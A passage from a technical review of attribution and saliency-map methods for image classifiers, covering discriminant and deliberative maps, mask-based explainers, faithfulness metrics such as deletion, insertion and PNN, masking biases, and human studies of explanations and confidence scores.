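Precision is the share of highlighted parts that count as distinguishing, and recall is the share of distinguishing parts that the method highlights. The last column shows the overlap between the kinds of parts highlighted in the two pictures. This overlap rose to about 0.5 when SCOUT could highlight 10 per cent of the image with VGG-16 or 20 per cent with ResNet-50.

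SCOUT's precision scores for beginners, 0.84 and 0.81, are close to what picking parts at random should give. Wang and Vasconcelos counted 80 per cent of all combinations of a part and two species as distinguishing, so a random part should give a precision of about 0.80 when the counter-class is also chosen at random. The scores for similar species are harder to judge, because fewer parts differ and the paper doesn't report a random baseline for them. The comparison also used the highest class probability as the confidence score, so it tested the version in which the score repeats A's map.

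SCOUT is much faster than the search. It processed 26.5 images per second with VGG-16, compared with 0.02 for the search, and 78.5 with ResNet-50, compared with 1.1.

### Teaching people to tell two birds apart

Wang and Vasconcelos then used the highlighted regions to teach people the difference between *Setophaga citrina*, the hooded warbler, and the Kentucky warbler. They chose these species because each varies a lot and colour alone doesn't separate them. The experiment had three steps:

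1. Students classified 20 pictures and could answer "Don't know". All of them chose "Don't know".
2. They studied 10 pairs of birds, with the distinguishing regions lit and the rest of each picture darkened. The instructions told them not to be distracted by the dark parts.
3. They classified 20 pictures without any highlighting, this time with only the two species as possible answers.

The average score in the last step was 95 per cent. Students who had seen randomly chosen regions lit scored 60 per cent, and those who had seen whole pictures lit scored 77 per cent.

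The control groups matter more than the improvement over the first test, because guessing alone would score 50 per cent once "Don't know" is no longer an option. The gap between 95 and 77 per cent suggests that pointing to a few regions teaches more than showing everything. But the main text doesn't state how many students took part, and they saw only one pair of species. The experiment also tests only whether the regions help people, which they could do without having influenced the classifier. Hand-drawn circles around the birds' heads, for example, might have worked just as well.

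### Regions that support two classes

A region that is positive for two classes can explain why a classifier is uncertain. In *Deliberative Explanations* (2019), Wang and Vasconcelos list such regions, each with the pair of classes it could belong to. They call each entry an "insecurity".

The method makes an attribution map for each class and one for a difficulty score, which is high for images that are hard to classify. At each position, it finds the three classes with the highest attribution among the image's five most probable classes. For every pair of classes that appear together in the top three at any position, it multiplies the two class maps and the difficulty map together, then thresholds the product to get the region for that pair.

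For a photograph of a glaucous gull, one entry marked the legs and belly, with California gull and herring gull as the competing classes. All three species have buff legs and a plain white belly. Another entry for the same photograph marked the bill and forehead, with western gull as the competing class. A region can also be ambiguous between two classes when neither is the predicted class. In a picture of a black tern, for example, the tail was ambiguous between Arctic tern and elegant tern.

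This list contains information that a mask for the predicted class lacks. A mask for "glaucous gull" could mark the belly as positive without showing that it supports other gulls equally. But the product doesn't establish that the support is equal, because rescaled scores of 1 and 0.5 give about the same product as 0.71 and 0.71. A region that favours one species by a wide margin can therefore count as ambiguous. A paired interval for the difference between the scores would distinguish the two cases.

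As with SCOUT, no general ground truth exists, so Wang and Vasconcelos scored the regions against parts with similar features in both species. They tested the 100 most difficult images in each dataset. All versions did better than randomly chosen regions, which had a precision of about 20 per cent on the birds. The best difficulty score again came from a separate network. On photographs of rooms and landscapes, the difficulty map added little. The average overlap with shared objects was 23.8 per cent with it and 23.3 per cent without it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs without it.

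They also showed the regions to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a region and examples of five species, and picked the two species it most likely came from. The workers' choice matched the method's pair for 51.9 per cent of its regions and 26.3 per cent of random crops of the same size. Random picks would match 10 per cent of the time. The workers agreed with each other on 59.4 per cent of the regions and 33.7 per cent of the crops. People therefore tend to find the same regions ambiguous between the same species.

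### One formula and several rivals

Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), in *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions*, put these maps into one framework called GALORE. Every map is a product of class maps and a confidence map, and the question determines which of them to turn upside down:

| Map | Class factors | Confidence factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A | none, or confidence |
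| Discriminant | A × low for B | confidence |
| Deliberative | A × B | difficulty |

The framework also helps explain a weakness in some difficulty scores. If difficulty is one minus the highest class probability, its rescaled map is the predicted class's map with high and low values swapped. A region with the maximum score for the predicted class then gets a difficulty of zero and is dropped from the list, even if it supports another class just as strongly. In GALORE's tests, only the score from the separate network improved the deliberative maps over a version without any difficulty score.

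To compare one class with several rivals, GALORE multiplies in one factor per rival, which is high when the region's value for that rival is low. A region then stands out only if its value is low for every rival, which matches the pattern of positive for one class and neutral for the others. However, moderate values for several rivals can reduce the product as much as a high value for one. The condition is easier to state with three-state labels. A region distinguishes class A from a set of rivals if the interval for $D_r(A,B)$ lies above the cut-off for every rival B.

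The set of rival classes should be small. Comparing one class with 999 others over 196 regions takes 195,804 tests, which would require a severe correction for multiple testing. Most of those comparisons would also be pointless, because classes such as husky and teapot are easy to tell apart. GALORE's tests used two rival classes at a time.

When the images were shifted by 1 to 10 pixels to test robustness, the average overlap between the highlighted regions before and after the shift was almost always above 75 per cent. Maps from trained networks located the correct parts better than maps from networks with random weights, so the maps depend on what the classifier has learned.

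### Masks trained to leave nothing behind

The mask-producing network in *What You See is What You Classify*, called the Explainer, gives each pixel of a class mask a value from 0 (hide the pixel) to 1 (keep it). The classifier itself stays fixed. Training combines four aims:

- The classifier should still recognise the labelled classes when only their masks are visible.
- The rest of the image should leave the classifier uncertain.
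- The masks should be small, including the masks for classes that are not in the picture.
- The masks should be smooth.

For the uncertainty, the Explainer minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\tilde p_c\log\tilde p_c,$$

where $\tilde p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ when the labelled classes' masks are hidden. This is lowest when all $C$ classes are equally probable. The region outside the mask is therefore neutral as a whole, in the sense that the classifier can't choose a class from it. Individual parts of it may still carry opposing evidence that cancels.

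The researchers tested the masks on a dataset with 20 classes, where equal probabilities would be 5 per cent each. They took all test pictures that contain a cat, hid everything outside the "cat" mask or outside the "dog" mask, and averaged the probability of "cat". They did the same for dogs and three other classes. Without a mask, "cat" averaged 72.8 per cent and "dog" 58.0 per cent:

| Method | Cat pictures, "cat" mask | Cat pictures, "dog" mask | Dog pictures, "dog" mask | Dog pictures, "cat" mask |
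|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 60.6 | 6.3 | 57.6 | 5.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7 | 9.0 | 41.9 | 8.2 |
| RISE | 49.6 | 41.9 | 45.1 | 23.7 |
| Real Time Image Saliency (adapted) | 72.6 | 59.2 | 61.2 | 57.6 |

RISE averages the effects of many random masks. Its "dog" mask preserved most of the evidence for "cat", as did the one from the adapted version of Real Time Image Saliency. When a picture was combined with the Explainer's mask for another class, the probability of the pictured class stayed close to the neutral 5 per cent, ranging from 2.7 to 8.9 per cent across all 20 combinations.

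The result shows that the "dog" mask reveals little of the cat. The Explainer may not have found features that belong to cats and not to dogs, because many cat pictures contain no dog and training pushes the masks of absent classes to be as small as possible. If the "dog" mask is nearly empty, the classifier receives an almost black picture with nothing to recognise, so the result doesn't show that the cat's visible features are irrelevant to "dog".

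Training may hide features that classes share. Suppose the classifier treats a furry ear as evidence for both "cat" and "dog". In a picture labelled only "cat", including the ear in the "cat" mask helps the classifier recognise the cat, while including it in the "dog" mask only adds to the area penalty. The Explainer therefore learns to assign the ear to "cat" alone. To find out whether the ear counts as evidence for both classes, one has to run the classifier on the ear and compare the two scores.

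## Testing whether the three labels are right

One way to test a label is to remove the region and measure the change in the class score. The score should fall for a certain-positive region, rise for a certain-negative one, and change little for a region that is neutral because it has no effect. If a region is neutral only because its estimate is unstable, the score could fall, rise or barely change. If the labels came from removal scores, removing the same regions one at a time with the same replacement only repeats the original measurement. The test is more informative if it uses a different replacement or removes several regions together.

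But joint removal can make correct labels look wrong. In the picture with two dogs, the removal rule correctly labels each dog neutral, yet removing both lowers the detector's output from 0.95 to 0.50.

### What deletion and insertion reward

The deletion test removes pixels in order of their attribution scores, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Both remain standard measures, and Yamauchi (2026) relies mainly on them in *Explaining Object Detectors*.

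Suppose that the log-odds of "dog" (in natural logarithms) are −7 for a blank image, and that four regions add 8 (face), 3 (fur), 0 (grass) and −2 (ball). The average of the five probabilities along each curve can stand in for the area:

| Order of the regions | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| face, fur, grass, ball (correct) | 0.177 | 0.715 |
| face, fur, ball, grass | 0.177 | 0.695 |
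| face, ball, fur, grass | 0.181 | 0.553 |

Removing the face lowers the probability to 0.002, so later steps hardly affect the deletion score. A map that ranks the ball above the fur scores only 0.004 worse. That mistake lowers the insertion score much more, but the insertion score barely changes when a map confuses the ball, which counts against "dog", with the irrelevant grass, and a mask with a negative state has to distinguish the two.

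Both tests also use only the order of the scores. Walker, Simon and colleagues criticise such tests in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* for ignoring the size of the attributions. Adding 10 to every score could turn every negative label positive without changing the deletion or insertion results.

The average drop, which Chowdhury and colleagues used to evaluate CAPE, has a similar bias. It counts losses of class probability but not gains, so a map that hides the ball gets a perfect score if it raises the classifier's confidence.

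### Masks that keep the original confidence

In 2026, *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* introduced the Metropolis-Hastings Explainer (MHE), which aims to include negative evidence in its explanations. MHE looks for partly hidden versions of an image that leave the classifier about as confident as it was on the full image. For example, if a ball lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6, showing the dog alone gives too high a probability, so the explanation should include the ball.

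MHE takes an image, a class and any classifier that it can run repeatedly. It works with masks of 8 by 8 cells, each visible or hidden:

1. Start from a random mask.
2. Propose a new mask by flipping some cells of the current one. The chance of a flip adapts to how well the current mask preserves the classifier's output.
3. Run the classifier on the newly masked image and measure the distance $d$ between this output and the original one.
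4. Accept or reject the new mask. After a rejection, the current mask stays in place.
5. After 4,000 rounds, add up the accepted masks, each weighted by the class probability it produced.

The acceptance probability in step 4 is

$$\alpha = \min\left(1,\; \frac{e^{-d_{\text{new}}}\,Q(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{e^{-d_{\text{old}}}\,Q(\text{old}\to\text{new})}\right),$$

where $Q$ is the probability of proposing one mask from the other. The new mask must also have a distance below a limit $\varepsilon$, normally 0.1. This limit does most of the selecting. If two masks both satisfy it, the exponential terms change the acceptance probability by at most about 10 per cent.

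A mask can match the original confidence of 0.6 without containing the negative evidence, for example by hiding the ball together with part of the dog. The final map is a sum of visible cells with positive weights, so the dog and the ball can both get high scores. MHE can therefore indicate which regions may matter, but determining their signs requires a separate removal test.

The search is slow because each mask depends on the one before. On a V100 graphics processor, MHE took 61.5 seconds per image, about 530 times as long as Grad-CAM, which took 0.116 seconds. RISE, which also uses thousands of masks, took 50.8 seconds when it ran them one at a time but 4.2 seconds in batches of 100. The supplement to the MHE paper suggests testing several proposals at once, which would give MHE some of the speedup that RISE gets from batching.

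### A score for positive, negative and neutral regions

The same paper proposes a metric called PNN, for positive, negative and neutral. It takes a map scaled from 0 to 1 and cuts it at two thresholds, by default $a=0.5$ and $b=0.1$. Scores from $a$ upwards count as positive, scores between $b$ and $a$ as negative, and scores below $b$ as neutral. PNN then hides each group in turn and measures three changes in the class probability:

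- $P_{\text{dec}}$, the decrease after hiding the positive group
- $N_{\text{inc}}$, the increase after hiding the negative group
- $N_{\text{mid}}$, the size of the change after hiding the neutral group

The published values fit the formula

$$\mathrm{PNN} = \frac{P_{\text{dec}} + N_{\text{inc}} - N_{\text{mid}} + 3}{5}.$$

A map whose three groups have no effect at all therefore scores 0.60. The maximum is 0.80, because the probability can't fall by more than its original value or rise by more than the remainder. The ImageNet results for VGG-16 include:

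| Method | Deletion | $P_{\text{dec}}$ | $N_{\text{inc}}$ | $N_{\text{mid}}$ | PNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.690 | −0.515 | 0.203 | 0.595 |
| RISE | 0.070 | 0.713 | −0.423 | 0.134 | 0.631 |
| MHE | 0.086 | 0.696 | −0.475 | 0.123 | 0.619 |
| MHE-pro | 0.130 | 0.715 | −0.162 | 0.070 | 0.697 |

MHE-pro runs MHE at four mask sizes, passing each result to the next. It has the best PNN in the table and the worst deletion score, so the choice of test can reverse the ranking.

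More seriously, every value in the $N_{\text{inc}}$ column is negative, which means that hiding the supposedly negative regions lowered the class probability. The same happened for every method on the other three image-only networks tested with ImageNet. MHE-pro came first on VGG-16 only because hiding its "negative" regions lowered the probability least.

The thresholds explain much of this. Most of these methods give a moderate score to moderately useful evidence, and PNN treats that evidence as negative. *Making the Classification Explanation Faithful to the Confidence Score* reports an ablation in which PNN is sensitive to $a$ but hardly to $b$. Raising $a$ moves positive regions into the negative group, so both $P_{\text{dec}}$ and $N_{\text{inc}}$ fall. The paper also concludes that in MHE's own maps, negative evidence dominates only between 0.1 and 0.2, while positive evidence dominates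 from 0.2 to 0.6. Positive evidence therefore dominates three quarters of the default negative range. The supplement recommends setting $a$ between 0.3 and 0.5, which would still put part of that positive range in the negative group.

PNN's developers say it mainly suits methods that give positive, negative and neutral regions separate ranges of scores. They add that it may be inappropriate for explanations of the full confidence, such as those MHE produces, where negative regions can score as high as positive ones.

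A three-state mask doesn't need thresholds on brightness, because its regions are already labelled and PNN's three removals can use those labels directly. Measuring the changes in bits would also help, because if the classifier starts at a probability of 0.95, hiding negative evidence can raise the probability by at most 0.05, however strong that evidence is.

### Replacement pixels carry evidence

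All these tests depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Painting part of a black cat black doesn't remove the evidence for "black cat" and may add to it.

Filling a hidden area with a colour that suits the class can still leave a misleading shape. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) reports that ResNet-family networks tend to classify images with scattered square patches missing as "maze" or "crossword". In the paper's tests, removing random patches reduced accuracy faster than removing the most important patches first, because the important patches were close together and removing them made the image look less like a maze. A deletion test on those images would rate a random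 map above a good one. The outline of a hidden area can also reveal the class, as when a grey patch is shaped like a dog.

Blurring changes the image less, but a classifier that tolerates blur may still recognise the blurred content. The region then appears neutral although the classifier relies on it.

If the replacement itself lowers the class score, it shifts every label toward positive. Suppose a grey square lowers the "dog" score by 1 bit wherever it is placed. A region with no effect then appears to contribute +1 bit, and a region that truly contributes −1 bit appears to have no effect. This may also have contributed to the negative $N_{\text{inc}}$ values, since hiding a wide band of scores can cover much of the picture. Covering random areas of the same size and shape provides a comparison that takes little compute, although those areas may contain evidence of their own.

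### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to train the classifier on images with missing parts. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, which removes from every image the pixels that an attribution method scores highest, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy falls. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this result to negative scores. A region can count against the predicted class because it is better evidence for another class, while still containing information about the right one. ROAR leaves such regions in place, and the retrained network learns to use them and stays accurate, which makes a correct attribution map look poor. In a picture of a kite, the negative pixels that ROAR left in place lay on the kite.

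Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them. If the map is good, a network trained on what remains should stay accurate. They retrain only the final classification layer, with 10 per cent of the data and 10 per cent of the training rounds, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. Keeping the highest-scoring pixels fixes the comparison between methods, but it leaves the negative labels untested because it discards the negative regions. Their other variant removes pixels by absolute score, which treats strong positive and negative evidence alike.

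Retraining also means that the test examines a different network, which may rely on different regions. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the network without using any explanation, then hides random parts during the test so that the test images resemble those used for fine-tuning. The researchers checked the procedure by deliberately degrading good attribution methods, so they knew the ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier metrics.

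Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking doesn't change the network's weights. It hides the region again at every layer and fills a narrow strip along its edge with averages of the visible neighbours, so that the filters don't react to a sharp border. With half of the 16 by 16 patches missing, a ResNet-50 stayed above 70 per cent accurate on ImageNet. The method relies on layers in which each output depends on a small neighbourhood of the input. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, so a simpler solution for them is to leave the hidden patches out of the input.

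Zhu and colleagues fill the hidden area with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic images. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that such a model may redraw a missing snout because a dog's face usually has one. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues add a term that steers the filling away from the predicted class. A detector of unfamiliar images scored 0.90 at telling ordinary deletion images from real photographs, and 0.69 at telling the diffusion images from real photographs. Guessing would score 0.50.

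The filling takes a few seconds per image at each step, whereas painting pixels black takes almost no time. A filling that avoids "dog" may also lower the probability of "dog" regardless of what it replaces, which would make neutral regions look positive. Zhu and colleagues test only whether the important pixels suffice, partly because this effect would distort a test of the unimportant ones.

### Does predictive uncertainty warn of a bad map?

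Testing every explanation takes a lot of computation, so a warning sign that takes little would be useful. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the classifier's epistemic uncertainty for this purpose, estimating it before making any explanation. If the uncertainty is below a threshold, an explanation method that takes little computation is enough. Otherwise, the system switches to a more thorough method or makes no explanation.

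Their main experiments used tables of measurements on wine, beans, rice and proteins. They added noise to an input and compared the ranking of its features before and after. The measure was Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and they called an explanation stable if it reached 0.7. Rejecting the more uncertain half of the inputs to a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, had the following effect. The first column follows from their published precision and recall:

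| Data | Stable among all explanations | Stable among those kept | Share of all stable explanations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64% | 73.5% | 57% |
| Beans | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 57% |

The warning was nearly perfect for beans and rice, but it also rejected about 40 per cent of the stable explanations. It was much weaker for wine. Mikriukov and colleagues link this to noisy quality ratings that made the classifier similarly uncertain about most inputs.

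The savings depend on the explanation method. If an uncertainty estimate takes $m$ runs of the classifier, an explanation takes $d$ runs, and the system rejects a fraction $\nu$ of inputs, the relative cost is

$$q = \frac{m}{d} + (1-\nu).$$

If every input gets 50 dropout runs, half of the inputs are rejected, and LIME uses 5,000 runs to explain each of the rest, the total is 51 per cent of the runs needed to explain every input. For a neural network with LIME on the wine data, however, the average stability of the remaining explanations fell slightly, from 0.747 to 0.725.

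Stable explanations could still be wrong, so Mikriukov and colleagues also removed the one to five features that each explanation ranked highest. The log-odds changed much more for inputs with low uncertainty, which they interpret as evidence of more faithful explanations. But the log-odds of a confident prediction start out more extreme, so they can fall further. Removing random features from the same inputs would show how much of the difference comes from the explanations.

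The test on images used a simple network, three classes of tomato leaves and only 100 test pictures. As noise increased over seven levels, average uncertainty rose and the similarity between the clean and noisy maps fell, with a perfect rank correlation of −1. This shows that noise affects both averages, but not that, among ordinary photographs, the uncertain ones have worse maps. The paper includes only a few examples of individual images, in which maps for uncertain pictures were more diffuse and changed more.

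The stability measure for the tables also ranks features by absolute score, so it can miss a change of sign. Low uncertainty doesn't rule out that the two networks agree on "dog" while one relies on the head and the other on the body. Gating can help decide which images need a closer look, but each region still needs its own interval.

### When the images change

A map tested on familiar photographs may perform differently on new ones. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, took a method that selects a small set of important regions and applied it to a bird classifier. They then added a term that favours regions where the network's response is stable under small random changes to its weights. Each entry gives the original method before the arrow and their version after it:

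| Images | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar bird dataset | 0.725 → 0.737 | 0.027 → 0.027 |
| Another bird dataset | 0.523 → 0.556 | 0.017 → 0.016 |
| Objects other than animals | 0.311 → 0.349 | 0.026 → 0.026 |
| Distorted bird pictures | 0.368 → 0.380 | 0.018 → 0.017 |

Insertion scores fell sharply on the unfamiliar images, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that existing methods explain such images badly. But deletion scores improved on the same images, as one would expect if the classifier was simply less confident throughout. A low class probability lowers both curves, whatever the quality of the map. Comparing changes in log-odds would better separate map quality from classifier confidence.

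The uncertainty term raised insertion in every row, but the gain was always much smaller than the loss. In object detection on familiar photographs, with one way of dividing the image, insertion rose from 0.351 to 0.373 but deletion worsened from 0.073 to 0.126. The selected regions supported a detection better on their own, but removing them did less damage. In such a case, a certain-positive label could therefore be right if it is based on the region alone but wrong if it is based on removing the region.

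### Tests with known reasons

Photographs aren't labelled with the regions that a network used. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, avoided this problem by using artificial data whose classes follow logical rules. Some inputs feed AND, OR or XOR gates (XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true), and the rest have no connection to the answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller compared 14 attribution methods on 21 such datasets and concentrated on networks with 100 per cent accuracy.

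A method made an error if at least one input needed for the answer scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. Averaged over the two classes, the error rates included:

| Method | Examples with an error |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50% |

The criterion is strict, since a single irrelevant input can cause an error by chance. Even so, no method was reliable in any of the logical settings.

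The results are a particular problem for defining neutral as a score of zero, because many methods gave the irrelevant inputs positive scores that varied a lot. Negative scores were ambiguous too. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried keeping them, setting them to zero and taking their absolute values, then chose whichever gave the fewest errors. Absolute values worked best for Integrated Gradients, so its strongly negative scores often marked inputs that the answer depended on. Setting negatives to zero worked best for KernelSHAP. A single rule for interpreting the sign of a score would suit some methods better than others.

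XOR gates caused problems for all methods. Making one input true makes the gate true if the other input is false, but false if the other input is true. The input's effect therefore has no fixed sign, which a single score can't express. Schwenke and Atzmueller expect such rules to be rare in photographs, where classes mostly depend on combinations of parts and on alternatives. They recommend scoring pairs of inputs when interactions matter.

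They also retrained networks on data with the low-scoring inputs hidden. These networks were often more accurate than the visible inputs could logically allow, because the pattern of hidden positions revealed the class, just as a dog-shaped grey patch would reveal a dog. Even after allowing for statistical guessing, accuracy exceeded the limit by an average of about 4 percentage points for the best of the 14 methods and 21 for the worst.

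### Checking the stated error level

Intervals from repeated maps measure how much the scores vary, not whether they centre on the right value. If a grey square always lowers the score by 1 bit, repeating the test a thousand times gives a very narrow interval around the wrong number. Similarly, a method that marked the centre of every picture as positive would be perfectly stable, whether or not that label was right. Checking that a 5 per cent error level is accurate requires regions with known effects.

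One way to start testing the labels is to add irrelevant features to the data. Mikriukov and colleagues added columns of random noise, retrained the classifiers and measured how much of the total attribution went to the original columns. For inputs with high uncertainty, more of the attribution went to the noise. But a network may use a feature that is irrelevant to the right answer. If it has learned to rely on a noise column by accident, a faithful explanation should give that column a score. The same applies to the irrelevant inputs in the logical datasets, because a network can reach perfect accuracy even if those inputs slightly change its output.

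A stricter test builds a known effect into the classifier. One can put a small symbol in the corner of each photograph, hide that corner from the original network, and add a fixed number of bits to the log-odds of "dog" whenever the symbol is present. The symbol's weight of evidence is then exactly that number. This works for explanation methods that only need to run the classifier, but for those that use gradients or feature maps, the effect has to be part of the network itself.

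If the true effect is zero and no minimum effect size is set, a 5 per cent error level should produce about 20 positive or negative labels in 400 photographs. The count would usually fall between 11 and 29 by chance, so a count of 40 would show that the intervals are too narrow.

With a minimum effect size, symbols of zero effect make the test too easy. Suppose that the minimum is 0.5 bits and that each interval extends 0.5 bits on either side of the estimate, which is two standard errors:

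| True effect of the symbol | Chance of a certain-positive label |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | about 0.003% |
| 0.5 bits | 2.3% |
| 1 bit | 50% |
| 1.5 bits | 97.7% |

Only symbols with an effect exactly at the minimum, both positive and negative, test the error level. Symbols with stronger effects show how much real evidence the mask leaves neutral, which is half of the regions when the effect is 1 bit. The error rate may be higher for real regions, because a symbol in an empty corner is easier to isolate than a snout that overlaps the rest of a face.

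## What happens when people are shown the uncertainty

A display can convey uncertainty about an image classification in three ways. It can give the classifier's confidence, such as a probability of 0.70 for "dog". It can show how reliable the explanation is, for instance by giving the snout a score of 1.2 bits with an interval from −0.8 to 3.2. Or it can hide the snout's score because the interval is so wide. A three-state mask does this by giving every uncertain region the same neutral colour.

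No known experiment has had people use a three-state mask. The evidence comes from studies of ordinary attribution maps, confidence scores and tables of numbers. *Uncertainty in XAI* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024), a review of the field, found a lack of human studies on any kind of explanation that comes with its own uncertainty.

### Liking a map and understanding a classifier

Adding uncertainty to a map is of little use if people can't read the map. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can, using networks whose reasoning the researchers could check. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written in the picture. In one training set the caption always named the object, and in another it was random. They then ran each network on pictures without captions to see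 whether it relied on the object or the caption.

Fifty online workers looked at attribution maps from these networks and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. Each worker did six tasks, and they identified the more important one in 52 per cent of the 300 answers. Guessing would give 50 per cent on average, and usually between 44 and 56 per cent. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

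People can like a map without understanding the classifier better. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from an ordinary network, a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its input, and a version of the resistant network that also smoothed its internal feature maps. The students rated each map from 1 to 5:

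| Network | "Sufficient information" | "I trust the classification" | Accuracy on clothes | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Resistant | 2.99 | 3.08 | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Resistant and smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students gave the highest trust ratings to a network that was about ten percentage points less accurate than the one they trusted least. The most trusted network's maps were sharper and less noisy, but they scored only slightly better than the ordinary network's on a removal test of faithfulness (0.23 against 0.22 for clothes, and 0.24 against 0.20 for CIFAR-10). The study measures how convincing the maps look, because it didn't ask the students to predict anything about the networks.

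Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, did ask for predictions. Sixty students each saw ten photographs with an explanation. For each photograph, they saw two versions with different parts hidden and chose the one that the classifier would more confidently assign to the original class. With a single attribution map, they got 5.3 or 5.4 out of 10 right, depending on the method, again close to the 5 expected from guessing.

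A third group got 8.6 right, a difference of about two standard deviations. Instead of one map, they saw a graph that starts from a few small sets of patches, each sufficient for at least 90 per cent of the original confidence, and shows how the confidence drops as patches are removed one at a time. They were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, unlike the groups with single maps. The test favours the graph because its questions, like the graph, concern partly hidden pictures. But it shows that people can learn how a classifier combines regions, which a mask with one label per region leaves out. In the photograph with two dogs, for example, the graph would show that either dog is enough.

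### Showing the classifier's confidence

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied people who predicted incomes with a classifier's help. According to *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), confidence scores helped these people match their trust to the classifier's reliability, but this was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. Explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect on trust. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason why the decisions did not improve: people also struggled with the cases in which the classifier had low confidence, so knowing when to ignore it did not give them a better answer.

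Some studies are more favourable. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which AI advice led to more accurate diagnoses when it included confidence scores. It also claims that people make better decisions when given an interval as well as an estimate, citing Bhatt and colleagues (2021), who argue for treating uncertainty as a form of transparency. However, *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a study in which making a system look more confident than it was improved people's accuracy, so better decisions don't prove that people understood the uncertainty.

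Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence scores on 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, with advice from a system that was right about 80 per cent of the time. The study compared images with a high score (90 per cent or more) and images with a low score against images without any score:

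| Outcome | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a five-point scale | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement, on a five-point scale | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Share of correct diagnoses | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |

The clinicians were slightly more sceptical of the classifier when its confidence scores were low, and they took longer over those images. But a classifier tends to give low scores to images that are hard to read, and clinicians might disagree with it more often on such images even without seeing a score.

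According to the abstract, high scores substantially increased trust and caused overreliance. But the increase in trust was not statistically significant, and the evidence for overreliance is a drop of 1.5 percentage points in correct diagnoses. The figures behind that evidence look wrong. The 1.5-point drop with high scores is reported as significant, while an 8.7-point drop with low scores is not. For both to be true, the estimate for low scores would have to be about 30 times less precise than the estimate for high scores. That is implausible for two groups of images in the same analysis, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.

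Uncertainty scores don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong answers. In a user study by Wang, Duell and colleagues, five medical experts saw nine pictures of blood cells, each with a prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. Three of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which encouraged agreement. The study had no group without scores, so we can't tell whether the scores reduced agreement with the wrong predictions.

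Explaining the uncertainty in words may not change much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of a system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation in a test with about 200 people. Their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.78 with uncertainty explanations, 5.70 with verdict explanations and 5.78 with none, a difference well within chance. People were more confident when the system was more certain, whichever explanation they saw.

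### Showing uncertainty about the explanation

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) reports the most direct test of attribution uncertainty. Participants played the role of quality inspectors who accept or reject wines. A system predicted each wine's quality from five chemical measurements and showed a bar for each measurement's positive or negative contribution. Two of the measurements, alcohol and vinegar taint, were noisy, so their contributions were uncertain.

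The experiment compared five displays: no explanation, plain bars, bars showing the uncertainty of each contribution, bars with uncertain contributions reduced, and a combination of the last two. Online workers each used two of the displays, for 15 wines per display. Showing the uncertainty helped people understand the system, but it slowed them down and didn't improve their decisions.

Interviews with 12 people, nearly all students, suggest why. One raised his estimate of the total uncertainty after seeing the uncertainty of each part, although the total on the screen hadn't changed. Others considered only one end of the interval. Cautious inspectors subtracted the uncertainty from the score, while another added it because the wine might pass.

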